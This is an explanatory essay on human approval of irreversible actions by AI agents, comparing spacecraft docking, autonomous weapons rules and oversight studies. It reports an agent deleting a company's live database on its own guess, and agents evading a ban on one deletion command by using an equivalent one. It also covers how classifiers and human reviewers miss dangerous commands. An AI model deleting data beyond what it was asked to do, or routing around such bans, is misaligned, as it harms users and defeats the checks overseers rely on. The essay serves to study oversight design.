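Tiredness explains part of this. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Shorter sessions would not have solved the problem, because testers missed most of the dangerous commands even at the start. They were working in a practice environment on code that wasn't theirs, so people guarding their own company's data might check more carefully, though the 97% approval rate gives little reason to expect it.

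A separate AI classifier that reviews each command before it runs blocked 89% of the same commands. Adding the testers as a second check would have helped little, because they stopped only six of the 116 commands the classifier let through. Using both would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Anthropic made this check the default for most individual and team accounts that August, replacing most requests for permission. The company has a commercial interest in agents that run longer without asking. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) accepted that the check is better than constant requests for approval, but pointed out that it still let 11% of the dangerous commands through. He wanted independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about resisting attacks, and preferred to keep agents away from data and tools that could cause harm. Anthropic still recommends that people review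 high-stakes changes to live systems.

The users were more careful with plans, rejecting 39% of those Claude Code put to them, compared with 3% of single commands. Plans are few, and they explain in ordinary language what the agent intends to do. Commands can be almost unreadable, and even a short one can hide a lot. Zhong and colleagues give the example of a routine-looking request to run a setup script, where approval allows whatever code the script contains. Astronauts at the 20 m hold are in a better position than most people who supervise agents, because they have only one decision to make, they know when it is coming, and they can see the craft.

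### Which 50 actions out of 50,000?

Suppose that a company's agents take 50,000 actions a day. All the figures in this example are invented unless they are credited to a study. If a person spends 10 seconds approving each action, the work takes

50,000 × 10 s = 500,000 s ≈ 139 hours,

or more than 17 people working eight-hour days. If one action in 1,000 is irreversible, only 50 need review. At 10 seconds each, that takes just over eight minutes. The company could afford five minutes for each one, enough to find out what the action would do, and finish in a little over four hours.

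Anthropic's measured share of 0.8% is eight times the invented one. It would mean 400 irreversible actions a day, and spending five minutes on each would take 33 hours, or about four full-time reviewers. That workload is still manageable, but many companies would be tempted to go back to 10 seconds per action.

Somebody or something has to pick out the 50, and a person can't review all 50,000 to find them. The agent could flag its own risky actions, but the PocketOS agent would not have flagged its deletion, because it had guessed that the command affected only test data. Engineers could write rules in advance, as Soviet engineers did for approaches to Mir, but the same deletion command can be harmless on one volume and disastrous on another. A separate classifier can take more of the context into account, but it will also make mistakes.

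Suppose the sorter misses 11% of the irreversible actions, the rate at which Anthropic's check missed dangerous commands. (That was a different task, so the number is only a guide.) Then five or six irreversible actions a day, or about 2,000 a year, go ahead without review. Suppose it also wrongly flags 1% of the harmless actions. That adds about 500 false alarms a day to the 44 or 45 irreversible actions it catches, so 92% of what the reviewer sees is harmless. At five minutes each, daily review time grows from four hours to 45. The reviewer is soon approving a long run of harmless requests, which is how Anthropic's testers came to miss so much.

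Most irreversible actions are what the user wanted. If one in 100 is a mistake, there are about 180 mistakes a year, and the sorter sends about 160 of them to the reviewer. A reviewer who does no better than Anthropic's testers catches 22, so about 160 of the 180 still go through. A reviewer who catches 80% of the mistakes they see stops about 130, and of the 50 or so that remain, 20 never reached a person. Improving the reviewer therefore matters more than improving the sorter if the reviewer performs like the testers, while both matter if the reviewer already catches 80%.

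Sorting actions one at a time can also miss harm that several actions cause together. An agent might delete old backups on Monday to save space, then delete the original data on Tuesday because a backup is supposed to exist. Each deletion looks recoverable when the sorter checks it.

Reducing the number of irreversible actions may be easier than finding them all. Zhong and colleagues built a file system called YoloFS that holds an agent's changes in a temporary area until the user accepts them. The agent can see what each command changed and return to an earlier state. Agents noticed and undid the damage in eight of 11 tests with hidden destructive side effects. In the other three, the changes looked right to the agent, but the user could still reject them. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded 99% of the time both with and without YoloFS, but needed fewer approvals with it.

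Undo works only for changes inside the system that keeps the copies. It cannot recall an email or a payment, so YoloFS asks the user before an agent opens a protected file. An undo period also helps only if someone notices the mistake before it ends. Railway's 48-hour undo period would probably be enough for a live database, because customers complain within minutes, but not for an archive opened once a year.

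### Docking controllers that learn

Docking computers have mostly followed rules that engineers wrote. Some researchers now want spacecraft to learn part of the job, mainly to capture dead satellites and debris. Debris may tumble, and it carries no transponder or docking target. *Current state of the multi-agent multi-view experimental and digital twin rendezvous* (Banker, Wozniak and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in development that uses one learned network to work out a target's position and orientation from a single camera, and another to choose the path.

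The path-choosing part uses reinforcement learning. The program flies many simulated approaches and gets a score for each, with points for progress and penalties for collisions, and training adjusts it towards whatever scores well. This can save engineers from deriving a steering rule for every kind of target. But a small change in the scoring, the information the program receives or the settings chosen before training can produce a program that flies differently. Banker and colleagues write that engineers must examine the stability and computing demands of such methods before putting them on a spacecraft.

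They do not propose letting the learned program fire the thrusters unchecked. It suggests a command, and a conventional controller looks for the closest command that respects a set of fixed limits. One limit makes the craft slow down as it gets near. If ρ is the distance to the target and v the relative speed, then

v ≤ ν₀ + ν₁ρ

where engineers choose ν₀ and ν₁. With ν₀ = 0.1 m/s and ν₁ = 0.001 per second, for illustration, the craft may do 0.4 m/s at 300 m and 0.1 m/s at contact, however fast the learned program wants to go. Other limits prevent collisions and keep the Sun out of the camera.

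The collision limit also requires that the craft can always stop in time. It uses a pessimistic figure for braking,

a = F/m − 3n²r − 2nv,

where F is the maximum thrust, m the mass, r the greatest distance allowed and v the greatest speed allowed. The last two terms are the orbital effects that pulled McDivitt off course on Gemini 4. With thrusters that can brake at 0.06 m/s², a range of 1 km and a top speed of 1 m/s, they take away about a tenth of the braking power. Engineers can work that out before launch without knowing anything about how the learned program makes its choices.

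A fixed list of limits is easier to certify than a learned network because inspectors can check it item by item. For each of the roughly 100 quantities the computer checked on the way to Mir, an inspector could ask why the limit was there and test what happened when a reading crossed it. A learned network may contain millions of numbers, none of which corresponds to a requirement an inspector could check. Testing the network in a few thousand situations doesn't guarantee how it will behave in the situations between them.

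Inspectors can instead count successes, but by the 3/n rule, showing with 95% confidence that a controller fails less than once in 1,000 dockings takes about 3,000 attempts without a failure. Only a simulator can supply that many, so the result depends on the simulator's accuracy, and a poor simulator had misled the crew of Soyuz 25. Retraining the network means starting the count again. Software with fixed rules can fail too, as Starliner's clock error showed, but engineers could correct that specific error once they had found it.

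Limits on a learned pilot also depend on accurate measurements. If the camera network puts the target 50 m further away than it is, the controller will enforce the speed limit for the wrong distance. Wrong measurements caused Igla to fail on Soyuz 15, and later DART, in much the same way. A sensor that does not depend on the learned network would protect against this better than further training would.

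Fixed limits are harder to write for an AI agent than for a spacecraft. Most of the danger in a docking comes from distance, speed and alignment, and limits on these apply whichever thruster fires. Many limits on coding agents apply instead to the text of a command. Zhong and colleagues found that agents got around a ban on one deletion command by using another that did the same thing. A rule that protects the file itself, whatever command is used, is much closer to a docking computer's speed limit.

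## Should a person have to approve or carry out an AI system's irreversible actions?

A person should have to approve an irreversible action if there is time to examine it and the person can find out what it will do. Requiring approval for every action would probably make people less careful, and when a missile is coming in, people could die while the system waits for approval. Most of the disagreement is about when a person has to decide, and spaceflight has used all five of the main answers.

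| Position | When a person decides | Example from spaceflight |
|---|---|---|
| A person performs the action | During the action | Shuttle pilots steering to contact |
| A person approves each action | Just before it | The poll at Crew Dragon's 20 m hold |
| The machine acts, and a person can stop it | During it, if something looks wrong | The ATV's retreat button |
| The machine acts within fixed limits and aborts by itself | Months earlier, when engineers set the limits | The automatic checks on the way to Mir |
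| Nobody delegates the action to the machine | Throughout | Starliner's crew releasing the parachutes |

One product can combine several of these. In January 2025 OpenAI released Operator, an agent that used a web browser for its user. According to OpenAI's announcement, *Introducing Operator*, users entered passwords and card details themselves, and the agent asked for approval before it placed an order or sent an email. On sensitive sites such as email, users had to watch what the agent did. OpenAI also trained it to refuse some tasks, including bank transactions.

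### Doing it by hand or approving it

Brody wanted pilots to steer because he thought people were good at controlling and bad at monitoring. The equivalent for AI is to let the system prepare an action and leave the last step to a person, as Operator did with passwords. Someone who has to take that step stays in practice and has some reason to find out what is going on.

But pilots learn about an approach by steering, while nobody learns what is in a database by typing a command to delete it. A person who pastes in a command that a chatbot wrote has carried out the action without judging it. Designers can reduce this problem by making people show that they know what they are doing. GitHub, where programmers store code, makes users type a project's name before they delete it. This helps users who have selected the wrong project by mistake, but not users who have a bad reason for deleting the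 project they meant to select.

In *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* (2023), Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues at OpenAI recommended that a person approve some of an agent's actions. They thought some decisions, such as making a large irreversible payment, were too important to leave to an agent even if it would rarely get them wrong. When a payment needs approval, doing nothing is usually safe, because no money moves if the reviewer is away or has doubts. The reviewer also needs only judgement, not the skill to carry out the action.

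The main objection to requiring approval is that people approve almost anything. Most of Anthropic's testers approved a dangerous command when they saw one. Shavit and colleagues had the same worry, especially about users who have to approve many decisions quickly without enough context. Defenders of approval can answer that companies should ask for it less often and at a better moment. Users reject an agent's plans much more often than its single commands, and a reviewer with only a few decisions a day can spend five minutes on each. But something else still has to pick out the right actions to review.

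### Watching it or setting its limits

In its 2026 study of agents' autonomy, Anthropic argued that requiring a person to approve every action would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer, and that it mattered more that people could step in when needed. This kind of supervision lets an agent work at full speed and leaves people free to focus on problems.

Relying on a person to intervene fails if the damage is done before anyone can react, and the PocketOS deletion took nine seconds. Supporters can reply that companies should slow such actions down, as Railway did when it added a 48-hour undo period. That is a good answer for databases, but it changes the problem by making the action reversible during that period. Defence against an incoming missile can't be delayed in this way. The case for supervised automatic defence is that a crew who had to approve every shot might be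 hit first.

In his book *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009), the roboticist Ronald Arkin proposed an "ethical governor", software that would check each shot a robot was about to take against the laws of war and the robot's orders, and block the shot unless it met every condition. Arkin argued that such a robot might behave better than a soldier because it would not be angry or frightened. It also would not need to shoot first to protect itself, so it could hold fire when in doubt.

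The conditions are hard to write. Engineers can give a docking computer a maximum closing speed, but "do not fire at civilians" requires the robot to recognise a civilian. The governor would also rely on sensors that could be wrong, as DART's collision-avoidance software did. Arkin's answer was to use these robots only on narrow missions, where they might face a limited range of moral questions. That makes his proposal more plausible, but also much less general. Holding fire or aborting is not always harmless, as Starliner's approach in 2024 showed.

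### Keeping AI out of it

Some people think AI should never be allowed to take certain actions. In *On Banning Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2012), the philosopher Peter Asaro argued that killing someone lawfully requires a human being to consider the reasons for and against it. In his view, a machine that applies a rule hasn't considered anything, so making it more accurate would not make the killing lawful.

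The Pentagon took coercive measures against Anthropic in February and March 2026 after the company refused to drop its safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that current models were not reliable enough for such weapons, but accepted that the weapons might one day be needed. A sufficiently reliable model would therefore resolve Amodei's objection but not Asaro's.

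The International Committee of the Red Cross takes a middle position. In 2021 it called on governments to ban autonomous weapons that target people, along with any whose effects nobody can adequately predict. It recommended human supervision for all other autonomous weapons, and limits on their targets, area and duration of use.

Critics of a ban reply that people also kill the wrong targets, and that a country which keeps AI out of its defences may lose to one that uses it. This argument is strong for missile defence but weaker for nuclear weapons, because a country whose submarines could survive an attack can wait and still strike back, and nobody can call back a missile launched by mistake.

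Even for nuclear weapons, "keeping AI out" could mean barring it only from the launch decision or from targeting as well. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft that would bar AI from any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. The committee did not adopt Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposal to ban AI from nuclear targeting too. Under the committee's draft, a president would have to make the launch decision but could choose from targets that an AI system had picked.

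### What makes human control meaningful?

In 2013, the British campaign group Article 36 popularised the phrase "meaningful human control" in the debate about autonomous weapons. Almost everyone could support it because nobody had defined it precisely. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven tried to define it in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018).

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven adapted two requirements from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility for a system made up of people and machines. On that theory, people control their actions in the sense that matters if the process behind those actions responds to reasons and is their own, even if they could not have acted differently.

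The first condition, tracking, is that the whole system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it. If those reasons or facts change, its behaviour should change accordingly. The second condition, tracing, is that what the system does must be traceable to at least one person involved in designing or operating it. That person must be able to understand what the system can do and to see that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

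Neither condition requires a person to be steering. Tsibliyev was steering the ship that hit Mir in 1997, but by this standard he had little meaningful control. He could not measure the ship's speed, the most important fact, so its movements could not respond to it properly. Crew Dragon's computer alone controls the last seconds of a docking, and nobody can intervene. People probably still have meaningful control, because engineers chose the computer's limits for reasons everyone shares and understand what it will do. Nobody could intervene in DART's flight either, but it failed the tracking condition because it could not detect that its speed reading was wrong.

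The theory is hard to apply to a system that learns. Engineers can check whether a docking computer responds to distance, but it's much harder to check whether a language model responds to a user's reasons for keeping a database. The PocketOS agent apparently pursued a goal its user shared, fixing a login problem, but missed the more important reason not to delete live data.

Tracing also looks too easy to satisfy, since a company could always name an employee as the responsible person. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven can reply that naming someone isn't enough if that person could not have understood the system. In *Meaningful Human Control: Actionable Properties for AI System Development*, Luciano Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues later turned the theory into requirements for designers, including that a person's responsibility should match their ability and authority to control the system.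 The Soyuz 8 crew had too little of both, since they had no way to measure their speed and had to wait for permission.

### Rules that people cannot follow

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that call for human oversight of such algorithms and concluded that people mostly cannot provide it. They follow bad advice, overrule good advice, and often do so in biased ways. Green thought such policies could also do harm, because an agency can use a faulty algorithm, point to the official who checks it, and blame that official if something goes wrong.

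Green wanted agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, and to provide evidence that the proposed oversight works, before the public reviews the plan. He did not conclude that they should let the algorithms run alone. Companies could meet much of his demand quite cheaply by showing their reviewers a few planted bad requests each month, as Anthropic did in its test, and counting how many the reviewers stop.

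Much of Green's evidence came from people who judge many similar cases, such as defendants awaiting trial. A person who reviews one database deletion a week, with time to look into it, might do better. Either way, his proposal would require a company to test that reviewer too.

The law professors Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price think that lawmakers often add a person to an automated system without deciding what the person is for. In *Humans in the Loop* (2023) they call one version of this mistake the MABA-MABA trap, after old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Lawmakers fall into it when they add a person to supply the judgement an algorithm lacks and assume that the combination will have the strengths of both. In practice the combination has weaknesses of its own, such as poor handovers between person and algorithm.

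They distinguish nine roles a person might play. The person may be there to correct errors, take over or stop the system in an emergency, give reasons for a decision, protect the dignity of those it affects, or be accountable for it. The person may also be there to slow the process down, preserve a human job, connect the system to its users, or simply show that somebody has been involved.

Each role needs different preparation. Someone who handles emergencies needs practice and a control that works immediately. Someone who has to justify a decision needs records and time. Someone who slows the process down helps even if they catch no errors. A reviewer who stops only 14% of dangerous commands is bad at correcting errors, but could still be useful for accountability if the company gives them real authority. Nobody can tell whether a reviewer has failed if the law doesn't specify their role.

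### Who takes the blame

A person whose main function is to be accountable can become what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone". *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) compares human operators to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver. In her account, the blame falls on the nearest operator, who may have had little control over what happened, and this protects the technology and its makers. Air France 447 was one of her cases, and the reprimands after Soyuz 15 fit the same description.

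More recently, a self-driving Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. America's National Transportation Safety Board found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never identified her as a pedestrian. Uber had set the car's emergency braking to be off whenever the computer was driving, and relied on the person behind the wheel to step in. The driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at a phone. Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable but charged Vasquez, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

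Vasquez was careless, which makes this a harder case than Soyuz 15. But Elish's theory predicts that even careless operators will take more of the blame than their share of the control justifies. An opponent could say that somebody has to answer for a death and that Vasquez was best placed to prevent it. But Uber had assigned a person to watch a mostly reliable machine for hours, which people are known to do badly. A rule that required a person to review every irreversible AI action could put workers in thousands of offices in the same position.

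### What the law requires

No major rule in force in December 2026 requires a person to approve every irreversible action by an AI system. The European Union's AI Act comes closest to a general rule on oversight. Article 14 requires the makers of "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for malfunctions, override or reverse its output, and stop it in a safe state. Article 14 also names automation bias and requires makers to help overseers stay aware of it.

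Article 14 requires approval only when a system identifies someone remotely from their face or other biometric data. Two qualified people must then separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it, though governments can exempt the police and border authorities. Another article requires organisations that use high-risk systems to give overseers the necessary training, authority and support. The Soyuz 8 and Soyuz 15 crews lacked at least one of these three.

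None of these oversight duties applies yet. In 2026 the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025, timeline updated October 2026). Mills reported in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (2026) that the delay did not change the duties. The EU postponed them partly because the European standards bodies had missed two deadlines for explaining how companies could comply. By October 2026 those bodies had published one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management.

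The Act excludes military systems. It would probably not have covered the PocketOS deletion either, because running a car rental firm's database isn't one of the listed uses.

The main rule for American weapons is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive allows weapons that, once switched on, select and attack targets without further human action, so it does not require a human in the loop. Such a weapon must keep to the time and area its commander intended. If it cannot, it must break off or get the operator's input before continuing.

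Three senior officials must approve most weapons of this kind before formal development and again before the military fields them. So the directive requires people to approve a weapon's design, but not each shot. Some supervised systems that defend bases, ships and vehicles against incoming weapons don't need this review. The directive also exempts cyber weapons, so it wouldn't apply to an AI agent that attacked an enemy's computers.

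Human Rights Watch (2023) called the directive an inadequate response to the ethical and legal problems of autonomous weapons. Allies use equally flexible wording. Britain asks for "appropriate human oversight" and NATO for "appropriate levels of judgment and care", according to The Cove, an Australian Army website. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* notes that participants in international talks have not agreed on a definition of lethal autonomous weapons.

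In June 2026, President Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive. The deadline was in early September, but the version on the Pentagon's website still dates from January 2023. Just Security, an online law and policy journal, argued in July that the update should tighten the definitions, because people use "autonomous weapons" to mean several different things.

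Trump's memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action as needed. A human on the loop would meet that definition. The memorandum also directs agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system the military depends on, or change it significantly without the government's knowledge and approval. Under that policy, the power to stop a military AI system would belong to the chain of command, not the people who built it.

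The Senate committee's draft is more specific than the current directive. Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, intervene or shut it down, and get enough data to monitor it. The weapon would need a fail-safe way to switch to manual control and a record of how it selected targets. The Pentagon would also have to keep a register of failures and near misses. These requirements cover some of what the Soviet crews lacked, but the draft is not law. It also urges the Pentagon to use autonomous weapons as much as it can.

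Guidance for civilian AI agents is more direct about irreversible actions, but it is voluntary. In January 2026 Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*. It advises organisations to set checkpoints that require a person's approval, for example before irreversible actions such as permanently deleting data. It also warns about automation bias and recommends checking whether human oversight works. Apart from being voluntary, this is close to what Green asked for.

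### What Trump and Xi agreed

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. He also said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

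One of these promises covers any military decision, which would include those made by a ship's automatic defences, while the other covers only major operations. "Involved" could mean that a person approves each strike, or that an officer starts an operation and leaves the machine to continue it. A weapon that met Directive 3000.09 would probably already satisfy the second, looser reading.

No written statement released after the talks contained the agreement Bessent described, according to Voice of America (November 2026). China's account referred more generally to keeping AI "always under human control", Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). Udinmwen wrote in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that more than a week after the meeting, neither government had explained how the understanding would work.

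The White House's published account of Xi's meeting with Joe Biden in Lima in November 2024 records a narrower commitment, in which both leaders affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. In September 2026 China and the United States also agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The channel could be useful after an accident even if the governments never agree on what human involvement means.

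### Where the positions part

Adding costs to the earlier condition for a useful supervisor puts the disagreements about information, time and reliability into one inequality. As before, p is the share of actions the system gets wrong, c the share of those that the reviewer stops, and f the share of good ones that the reviewer blocks. If a wrong action does harm H, blocking a good one costs D, and each review costs R, then approval is worth having if

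pcH > (1 − p)fD + R

Suppose a company's AI system makes $1 million payments and sends one in 1,000 to the wrong place, where the money can't be recovered. A human reviewer catches half of these mistakes but also blocks 1% of the good payments, which costs $1,000 each time. Each review costs $50. On average, a review then prevents $500 of losses and costs about $60, including the cost of blocked payments. A reviewer who caught only 13.6% of mistakes, the rate in Anthropic's test, would still prevent $136 of losses per review, so even a poor reviewer would be worth paying for.

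If the system improves until it gets only one payment in 10,000 wrong, the better reviewer still costs $60 per payment but prevents only $50 of losses. Fixed limits or an undo period would then make more sense than approval.

Missile defence is different because wrongly holding fire can lead to as many deaths as wrongly firing. If D equals H and the review itself does no harm, the inequality reduces to the earlier condition, pc > (1 − p)f. The reviewer then has to be very accurate and may have only a minute to decide.

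A reviewer's ability to catch mistakes depends largely on having information the machine lacks. In September 1983, Soviet satellites reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, reported a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would involve far more than five. He was right, and he had used knowledge that the warning system lacked. The Patriot crew in 2003 had little knowledge of that kind. Before requiring approval, it is therefore worth asking what evidence the reviewer will have besides the AI system's own account.

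An AI system's reliability is hard to establish. By the 3/n rule, showing with 95% confidence that a system gets fewer than one irreversible action in 10,000 wrong takes about 30,000 such actions without a mistake. A company whose agents take 50 a day would need 600 days, and would probably have changed models long before then. Companies could pool their records, but an agent that handles payments reliably may still make mistakes with databases. For now, few companies could justify removing human approval for actions that do serious harm on the basis of an agent's record.

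The inequality leaves out responsibility. In *Killer Robots* (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow argued that if a weapon makes its own choices, it may be unfair to blame either the programmer or the officer for a death, and pointless to blame the machine. He thought it wrong to fight a war with weapons if nobody could be held responsible for what they did. Requiring a person to approve each shot seems to solve this, but a person who cannot judge the shot will probably become Elish's crumple zone, blamed for a failure they had little control over. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would hold responsible the designers and commanders who understood the weapon, without requiring a person to act at the last moment.

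Asaro would not accept that, because he thinks a person who is about to be killed is owed a decision made by a human. If he is right, no improvement in p or c would justify leaving that decision to a machine. His argument applies to killing, and perhaps to imprisonment, but hardly to deleting a database. For most irreversible actions by AI agents, the choice between approval, supervision and fixed limits can depend on what works.
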